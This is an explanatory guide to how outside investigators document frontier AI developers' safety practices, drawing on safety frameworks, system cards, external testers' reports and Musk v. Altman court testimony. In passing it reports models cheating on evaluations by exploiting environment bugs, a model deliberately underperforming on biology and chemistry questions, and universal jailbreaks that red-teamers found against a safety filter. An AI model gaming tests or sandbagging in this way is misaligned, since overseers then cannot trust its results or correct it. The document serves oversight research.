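# How outsiders document the safety practices of frontier AI companies

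## What an outside investigator is trying to establish

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its safety practices are what it does to keep those models from causing severe harm, as distinct from what it says or promises. Most public knowledge of these practices comes from the companies themselves. Laws are slowly changing that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, notes that an Illinois act will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, from January 2028 at the earliest.

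For now, journalists, academics and nonprofit researchers learn about a company's safety practices from three kinds of source. Desk research uses documents and records that anyone can obtain. A company survey is a questionnaire the company answers as an institution. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with first-hand knowledge of the company's work.

### What counts as a safety practice

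Before a release, developers test whether the model could help someone do serious damage, or do it unaided. They usually test for risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For example, OpenAI put 350 virology troubleshooting questions to GPT-5.5 and had it attack 15 emulated computer networks, according to the Future of Life Institute, while Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe Claude Opus 4.7. Each developer compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. It then reports the results in a system card (also called a model card), which is published with the model and covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

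External testing is similar work by people outside the company, usually before release. Some testers are government bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. Others are companies or nonprofits, such as METR in Berkeley, California.

Developers make a model harder to misuse by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse and banning users. These safeguards depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Removing them from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, is trivial, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out. Security is therefore a safety practice too, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can remove the safeguards just as easily. Outsiders know less about security than about the other safety practices.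 The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on their investment in protecting weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

Companies also use their models internally, often before the public can. OpenAI told the institute that it monitors the reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents, with alerts for anything that may break company policy.

An investigator also tries to establish who can stop a release. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt one independently of the executives, and it urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Sometimes pressure to limit a release comes from outside the company. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to.

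### Four levels of claim

Arguments about whether a company is careful tend to run together four different claims:

1. what the company says;
2. what it commits to;
3. what it does;
4. whether that is adequate.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next.

A commitment is a company's statement that it will do something, specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company did it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it described the work before launch as "our most extensive evaluation period yet". That may well be true, but it isn't a commitment, because OpenAI could spend much less time evaluating its next model without breaking a promise.

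A commitment also doesn't show what happens in practice. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had carried out their published safety frameworks. OpenAI ticked "Published & Implementation in progress". By OpenAI's own account, then, its framework did not fully describe how it worked, and readers had no way to tell which parts were inaccurate. Anthropic and Meta each answered that most of their framework was in operation, and Google DeepMind answered that all of its framework was. Those answers are about the third level, but they are still company statements. The institute admits that it cannot verify them and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

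Investigators most often overreach in the last step, from showing that a practice exists to judging it adequate. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report which argued, in part, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from the company and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. This does not mean the risk was high. Anthropic's report shows that the company assessed the risk, but the claim that it did so well enough needs a standard, which the investigator has to state.

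A company's silence is just as easy to misread. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention pre-release safety testing. Transformer reported this as a serious problem but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have done tests and kept them private. Desk research could support the claim that DeepSeek published no safety tests for v3.2, but not that it did none.

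### From a vague question to a claim that can be checked

The question "Is this company careful?" has no answer that two people with different instincts would both have to accept. A narrower claim is more useful, such as "independent experts had enough time and access to test this model before its release." Several words in that claim are still vague, so an investigator needs to break it into more specific claims.

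| Part | What to find out | Where the answer may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Names of the testers, and any money or business that ties them to the developer | System card and testers' reports for the names; company survey for the ties |
| Which version | The model the public got, or an earlier one | System card, testers' reports, company survey |
| How long | Days of working access, for each tester | Company survey, insiders; sometimes a tester's report |
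| What access | Safety filters on or off, reasoning visible or hidden, limits on use | Testers' reports, company survey |
| Who could act on the result | Whether testers could publish freely, and whether anyone could delay the release | Testers' reports and the safety framework for formal powers; insiders for whether anyone used them |

Two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, show what filling in this table is like. The Future of Life Institute's index covers GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in preview on June 26, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

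**Who tested.** OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a long list of testers for GPT-5.5, including CAISI, UK AISI and three specialist firms (Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular). When asked about independence, OpenAI said it had no financial ties to CAISI, UK AISI or METR, but made no such statement about the other organisations. METR had chosen not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity. The list is respectable, but much shorter if "independent" is read strictly.

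People disagree about how strictly to limit evaluators' ties to the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access and tokens (usage credit), according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic, by contrast, chose the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider with access much like an employee's. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An investigator doesn't need to settle this dispute, but does need to say which ties count.

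An outside investigator needs to establish which version of a model was tested. Developers keep changing a model until late in development, and testers often get a checkpoint, a version saved before the work is finished. After testing OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the American and British institutes warned that an updated version might give different findings, and that their results should not be read as showing that the model was safe or fit for release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Developers can also change a model after their own last tests. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in a questionnaire response that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety evaluations, and had not mentioned them in the model card summary.

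The same survey asked for the longest continuous access that any one external tester had. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both chose "more than two weeks", and the next option up was "more than three". The institute's evidence sheet has no figure for the other seven companies. Because the question asked only for the longest access, other testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have had far less.

Insiders gave a different picture in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. The complaint covered both staff and outside groups. The report is compatible with the survey answer because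 the two concern different models about a year apart, and the survey answer describes a best case while the report describes the time testers had recently been getting.

Vague wording about testing time can mislead readers. METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time", and TechCrunch repeated the claim in the headline of a story excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A later correction, preserved in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, clarified that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time than for o1. METR would have prevented the confusion by giving the number of days.

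The survey listed five levels of model access. The lowest is the ordinary service with its filters on. Google DeepMind reported the second, the same model with the filters off. OpenAI and Meta reported the third, a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches a model to refuse. The top two are permission to retrain the model and direct access to its internal workings, and none of the three companies reported either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The list does not include how long the access lasted.

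An investigator needs to establish who could publish a tester's findings and who could act on them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the staff checked for confidential material and that their review changed no conclusions. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and that readers should not take the exercise for "robust formal oversight". A tester who is free to publish still cannot hold back a release, so the investigator also has to find out who inside the company received the findings and what they could decide.

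"Release" usually means public release, but a company can deploy a model internally first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external tests of its model finished after broad internal deployment, whereas Meta's finished before. OpenAI's tests therefore came late for someone worried about what AI agents might do inside the company.

Whether access was enough is harder to establish, and an investigator who says it was has to say for what purpose. METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol when it tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden shortcuts, that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted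 as success, and METR called neither figure robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It also wrote that tests before release cannot establish whether training is teaching models to evade monitoring, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems. Access that is enough for a rough judgement of capability can therefore be far from enough for a judgement about concealment.

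### Who does the investigating

The practice is recent. METR's own list of evaluations begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, which it tested in partnership with their developers. METR was then part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center; Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022, and it announced its spin-off in September 2023, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

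Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published one of the first scorecards, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023 and a second edition in May 2024. That year Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a one-man watchdog site that compared what companies were doing with what he thought they should do. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's index also dates from 2024 and reached its fourth edition in summer 2026. That edition has 37 indicators, each a defined item on which the scorecard collects evidence about every company, and it excludes information that appeared after June 3.

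Journalists do most of the work with insiders, as in the Financial Times story. Whistleblower-support groups such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative help people at AI companies who want to flag a risk. The initiative also supported the Future of Life Institute's research on company whistleblowing policies. Insiders may need this help because some have signed non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts that forbid them to criticise the company. The institute faults Meta for actively enforcing one.

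These groups use each other's work. The institute's index includes evidence from SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the press, which saves labour but makes agreement between scorecards weaker evidence than it looks. Corroboration means support from a source that does not depend on the first one. The reports in Semafor and on Investing.com about OpenAI's testing time both rely on the Financial Times, so they count as one source.

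In 2026 companies also began giving outsiders internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later that year Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then redacted much of the result, and Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

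## Reading what the companies publish

Outsiders who study a frontier developer through its publications rely mainly on its safety framework, which contains most of its commitments, and its system cards, which contain most of the public evidence on whether it kept them. Taking the following steps in order produces a record that someone else could check.

1. List every document that bears on the claim. For the claim about independent experts, that means the framework, the system card, the testers' own reports and any announcement in which the company promised outside testing. Some companies have more than one framework. OpenAI has both a *Preparedness Framework* and a *Frontier Governance Framework*.
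2. Save a dated copy of each document, because companies replace old versions. A copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public store of old web pages, is better than a private file, since nobody has to trust the investigator about the date.
3. Copy out each commitment word for word, with its version and page number. A paraphrase can settle a doubt about meaning that later turns out to be the whole dispute.
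4. Mark whether the company wrote that it "will" do something or that it "may", and note any conditions.
5. Compare each new version with the last, line by line, and look for a published reason for every change.
6. Match each commitment to a later act that kept or broke it, using the version in force on the day of the act.
7. Record what is missing, as "not found in these documents" rather than "not done".

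Distinguishing what a company says it will do from what it says it may do takes more judgement than it seems. OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that it does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold (the lower of two, below Critical) until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". This wording is firm, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. An outsider can check whether OpenAI published an argument that the risks were low enough, but that doesn't show that they were.

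### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI has done this kind of close reading for most of the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the quotes behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

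The possible scores are 0% (the framework does not mention the matter), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% (exemplary). A firm commitment scores higher than a discretionary one. One criterion is whether the company describes the most risk it would accept in each area. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI got 50% for setting a numerical limit on misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none on loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

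One researcher scored three of the four parts of each framework, and a second scored the fourth, on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. This sort of review catches mistakes and uneven treatment, but it is less likely to catch a bias all four people share, which is one reason the published quotes matter.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company published. This time the team left out system cards and research papers, and gave three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to continuing work, whereas a card or paper may describe something the company did once. Anthropic, for instance, described an open-ended search for unknown risks in a 2022 paper, but outsiders could not tell whether it still did this. Second, including these documents would have favored companies that publish a lot. Third,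 cards vary so much in depth, even within one company, that scoring them consistently would have been difficult.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing text from its peers on every criterion.

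| Part of the framework | What SaferAI looked for | Median | Best of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, accounts of how harm could come about | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts; thresholds for danger and for safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
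| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, audits, board oversight, openness | 20% | 75% |

The best-of-peers figure is more informative than the ranking. The team acknowledges that its criteria are aspirational, and a young industry could be expected to score badly by the standards of nuclear power. But a company has less excuse for omitting a sentence that a competitor has already published. This applies most to governance, where banks and airlines worked out the methods long ago, and less to risk analysis, where some of the methods may not exist yet.

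The results also bear on the claim about independent experts. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None scored above 25% on having outsiders vet or contribute to its test protocols. Anthropic (50%) and OpenAI (25%) scored highest on letting outsiders repeat their tests, but both kept the decision to themselves. So a reader could not have predicted from the frameworks that a given model would get unrestricted and thorough outside testing, whatever happened in practice.

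Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could set a danger threshold far too high, or promise an audit and choose a weak auditor, and still get credit. A company with careful staff and a vague policy may score below one with careless staff and a detailed policy. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five leading developers. One explanation the team offers is that smaller companies can promise more because they face less pressure to keep their promises. The scores also cover only companies that had published a framework. Cohere scored lowest, but six other companies that made the Seoul promise, including Mistral, had published none and were not scored.

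SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42, an Emirati company, came third, with 90% for external audits and 90% for its management risk committee. Readers can check the quotes behind those scores, and nothing in them points to favouritism. Even without favouritism, a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will probably write a policy that meets more of them. So although G42's rank is decent evidence about its framework, it is only weak evidence about how the company handles risk.

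### Comparing versions

A score describes one version of a framework, and some companies revise theirs every few months. In February 2025, xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to an AI Lab Watch comparison that Stelling and colleagues cite. The final version, published in August, did not include the thresholds. This sequence looks bad, but it does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, and xAI can fairly answer that drafts are subject to change.

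Other changes are easier to miss because only the verbs change. In February, xAI committed to having external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. By August it wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted copies of what it publishes. Its commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify". An investigator checking the claim about independent experts would record that xAI had a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards in February and none in August, and that the study found no clear justification for the change.

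Google DeepMind's framework lost detail between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in governance, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The new version also changed a threshold for AI-driven research from a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It allowed Google DeepMind to consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors when deciding on deployment. Stelling and colleagues lowered several scores as a result. They also warn that a company can simplify a document while tightening its practice, and that outsiders can't tell whether it has done so without a log of changes and reasons. The Future of Life Institute, however, credits the updated framework with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment.

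Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues, who had scored version 2.2, note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning with the change. They also cite an argument made in connection with it, that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. The idea is that assessors have a reason not to find danger if finding it automatically stops the work.

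Anyone who had saved the old text could see that the pledge already had an exception. In version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it used the exception, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The revision moved this exception closer to being the rule, which weakened the pledge, but less than "Anthropic dropped its pause pledge" suggests. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the revision, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided similar pledges. Anthropic gave reasons for its revision, so critics could at least argue with them, which is impossible with xAI's missing thresholds.

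### Matching promises to acts

Grok 4 is also a simple case of a company not doing what it promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results. It then released Grok 4 without a system card. The version of the framework in force in July 2025 was the February draft, so an investigator should quote the promise from that text and expect xAI to reply that it wasn't final. As with DeepSeek's v3.2, the missing results do not show that nobody ran the tests.

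A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, shows how much can depend on a single clause. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models rated High to also have safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research), and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Because a new California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the group alleged that OpenAI had also broken the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegations and OpenAI's reply.

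OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had already called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model. It wrote that it had meant the safeguards are necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, it said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

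The dispute is partly about what the framework required. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Stein-Perlman had published his own reading, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on AI Lab Watch in April 2025, well before the dispute. He thought High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. This is closer to the Midas Project's reading than to OpenAI's, and he had no stake in the later dispute. His "probably" does give OpenAI some support on the narrower point that the text was unclear.

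If OpenAI's reading is right, what matters is whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the published evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it has no robust tests for such autonomy and had to use substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It also says there that the model's cyber results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and reports that CAISI saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. But Irregular, one of the outside testers, reports in *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next.

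In a part of the card that got less attention, OpenAI also wrote that it was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate as a safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. If the critics are right about the clause, OpenAI has come close to documenting the breach itself. Under OpenAI's reading, there was a breach only if the model had an ability that OpenAI admits it cannot measure well.

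An investigator could safely publish that OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity but released it without safeguards that its framework, on a natural reading, required. The investigator could add that OpenAI says it meant something narrower. The documents don't establish that OpenAI broke the law, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune changed the headline of Nolan's story and moved OpenAI's denial higher up the same day it ran, so dated copies of press reports are worth keeping too.

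OpenAI promised to clarify the clause in a later version, which will make the February wording harder to find. The wider disagreement over how to read the framework continued in July, when Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that another OpenAI model, used internally, appeared to have reached the Critical level (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026).

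### Reading the test results

System cards report results as well as showing whether a company kept its promises, and a reader has to check whether those results support the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* and argued that the results mostly did not. His main complaint was that the companies rarely explain why a result indicates safety, or what result would have changed their minds.

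OpenAI's o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but were close. It may have been right, but a reader could not tell how it set the threshold. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

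He also doubted that the companies had tried hard enough to get the best out of their models, a task known as elicitation. If a tester gives a model poor tools or a single attempt, the score will be lower than a determined user could get. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 for METR. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's tests had failed to show that its model was safe, though he did not think the model was dangerous.

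He calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis, and that weakens any estimate of how common the problem is. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found similar gaps when it more systematically checked the chemical and biological test results in three companies' reports against STREAM, a reporting standard of 23 criteria. For one test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and for another 8 of 22. The best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. Yet 16 of the 23 criteria were each at least partly met by at least one report. As with the frameworks, companies often leave out information that a competitor has published.

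Outside the frontier, too, safety claims tend to have weaker support than other claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims in 68 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford's benchmark project. About 38% of all claims had good support, but only 26% of safety claims did.

In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI answers some of the criticism on cybersecurity by laying out its argument clearly enough for readers to dispute it. The company names three skills that serious past attacks required, says which test represents each skill, lists each test's weaknesses, and explains that passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

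Other results are hard to interpret even when a company reports them fully. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that assessments of whether models are aligned are less reliable than developers make them out to be, partly because models can often recognise a test and might underperform on purpose. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research caught the model occasionally underperforming on purpose on questions about biology and chemistry.

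### What the cards reveal about outside testers

In 2024, AI Lab Watch examined how much outsiders tested models before release. The public record suggested that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and had received no special access since, though many people in AI safety assumed it had a standing arrangement with the big developers. METR's own list of evaluations fits this, with no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. The only recent case AI Lab Watch found was Google DeepMind sharing Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including UK AISI. Those groups got the models with safety training in place and were not allowed to retrain them. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that it would say more about independent audits later that year, but AI Lab Watch found almost nothing further.

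That picture is now out of date, since OpenAI alone lists several outside testers for each major model. But AI Lab Watch's distinction between external red-teaming and external evaluation is still useful, because a company can describe both as testing by independent experts. In red-teaming, a handful of specialists probe a model for perhaps ten hours each, while in evaluation, a team runs a suite of tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours building.

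The GPT-5.3-Codex card shows how much a system card from 2026 can contain about testers, time and access, and how unevenly.

| Tester | What it tested | Version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Attack skills | "Near-final, representative" | Not given; up to 1,000 turns per challenge |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | "Near-final, representative" | Not given |
| CAISI | Attack skills, including a search for unknown software bugs | Early access to GPT-5.3-Codex | Total not given; some analysis ran for tens of hours |
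| UK AISI | Safeguards | Early access, including a version with an automatic blocking system | About 10 hours of manual red-teaming |
| Red-teamers the card does not name | The blocking system | Earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex | 3,526 hours |

The most impressive figure in the table, the 3,526 hours of red-teaming, is also the least relevant to the claim, because those red-teamers never had GPT-5.3-Codex. They attacked the blocking system while it was protecting older models, though OpenAI thinks a newer model would probably not change the results much. The card doesn't make clear whether the red-teamers were independent of OpenAI. They found six universal jailbreaks, which are methods that got past the blocking system on every request in a test set. OpenAI decided these were no reason to delay the launch, because it had other safeguards behind the blocking system.

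UK AISI developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. If UK AISI had found no jailbreak in that time, that would have been poor evidence that none existed.

Gaps like those in the table are normal. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had. A company can omit a fact for an innocent reason, such as a tester's wish for confidentiality, or an embarrassing one, such as the tester having had only two days to work. Because the company chooses what to publish, the gaps are unlikely to be random, but an investigator can't infer the reason for a gap from the gap itself. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta stated that it had tested its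 Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but published no results, so readers can't tell from the documents alone whether the results were good or bad.

A tester's own report is worth reading even when the card seems complete, because it can sometimes fill gaps. OpenAI and Irregular published the same scores for GPT-5.3-Codex: 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading detection. OpenAI described the model as a clear step up on its own simulated networks, where it passed 80% of the scenarios, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular judged the model "materially similar" overall to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. These judgements can both be right because they rest on different tests, but OpenAI's summary of Irregular's work in the card omits Irregular's overall judgement.

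## Records the companies did not choose to publish

A company decides what goes into its system cards, but it has less control over records that the law requires it to make or that come out in a lawsuit. These records are useful for checking the company's own account because a false statement in one can bring a penalty, and because some, such as old emails, were written by people who did not expect outsiders to read them. They aren't neutral, though, since someone chose what to ask for and what to hand over, usually for reasons that had little to do with AI safety.

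### Court exhibits and testimony

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company, claiming that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned a charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

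Outsiders could follow the Musk v. Altman trial almost as it happened. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day. A court notice, *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), announced live audio from May 4, and The Verge (2026) kept a running list of exhibits with the important ones marked. Most cases get less attention, so investigators have to look up the filings on PACER, the federal courts' paid document service, or on CourtListener, which has free copies of many filings.

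If a company has filed a document under seal, an outsider can ask the judge to unseal it. Lawyers from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press did this for the journalist Jacob Silverman, who wanted to see a sealed list of those with a financial interest in Musk's X Corp. Former employees suing the company could see the list, but the public could not.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave some of the most specific safety testimony in Musk v. Altman. In a video deposition (sworn testimony recorded before the trial), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI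 as its general counsel, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said no.

No safety framework or system card would contain this testimony. It suggests that whether a model went to review could depend on one executive double-checking another, which bears on who can act on a test result. But it doesn't show that OpenAI released the model without review, because Murati said the board did review it. Murati also has a commercial interest, since she left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded a competitor. But she criticised the directors' decision to fire Altman in 2023, so she was not simply helping Musk's case.

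The jury also heard from David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyer had asked Schizer to assume this had happened, so his opinion is not evidence that it did. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but that matters less than the assumption in the question. If GPT-4 Turbo was the model Murati described, her testimony conflicts with part of that assumption.

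Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described a clearer failure of process. Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed to get into the habit of following its own process before models became more powerful. She also testified that OpenAI had dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of more advanced AI, and its Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping such AI under human control.

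Opposing lawyers chose which facts came out. Musk's side called Campbell, and OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Musk agreed under oath that xAI carries the safety risk he sees in running an AI company for profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. His lawyers had tried to exclude evidence about xAI's business and its chatbot, Grok. The judge allowed evidence on how far the two companies compete, but said she would not let the case turn into a mini-trial about xAI. So the trial was always going to reveal more about OpenAI's safety process than about xAI's, and that difference is not evidence that OpenAI's was worse.

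Witnesses also have their own reputations to protect. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central dispute as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control, so each had a strong reason to present himself as the careful one.

Court records often arrive years late, too. A June 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" became public on April 29, 2026. Several witnesses gave depositions in 2025 about Altman's firing in November 2023. An email from the time is usually better evidence of what someone said than testimony given two years later, though a lawyer may have picked it out of a long exchange.

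### Tax filings

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI files a return each year with the IRS, the American tax authority, and anyone can read it. The return includes a description of the organisation's "mission or most significant activities". Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024, writes that they have legal weight because the IRS can use them to judge whether the organisation should keep its tax exemption. He recommends ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a free database, for finding the returns.

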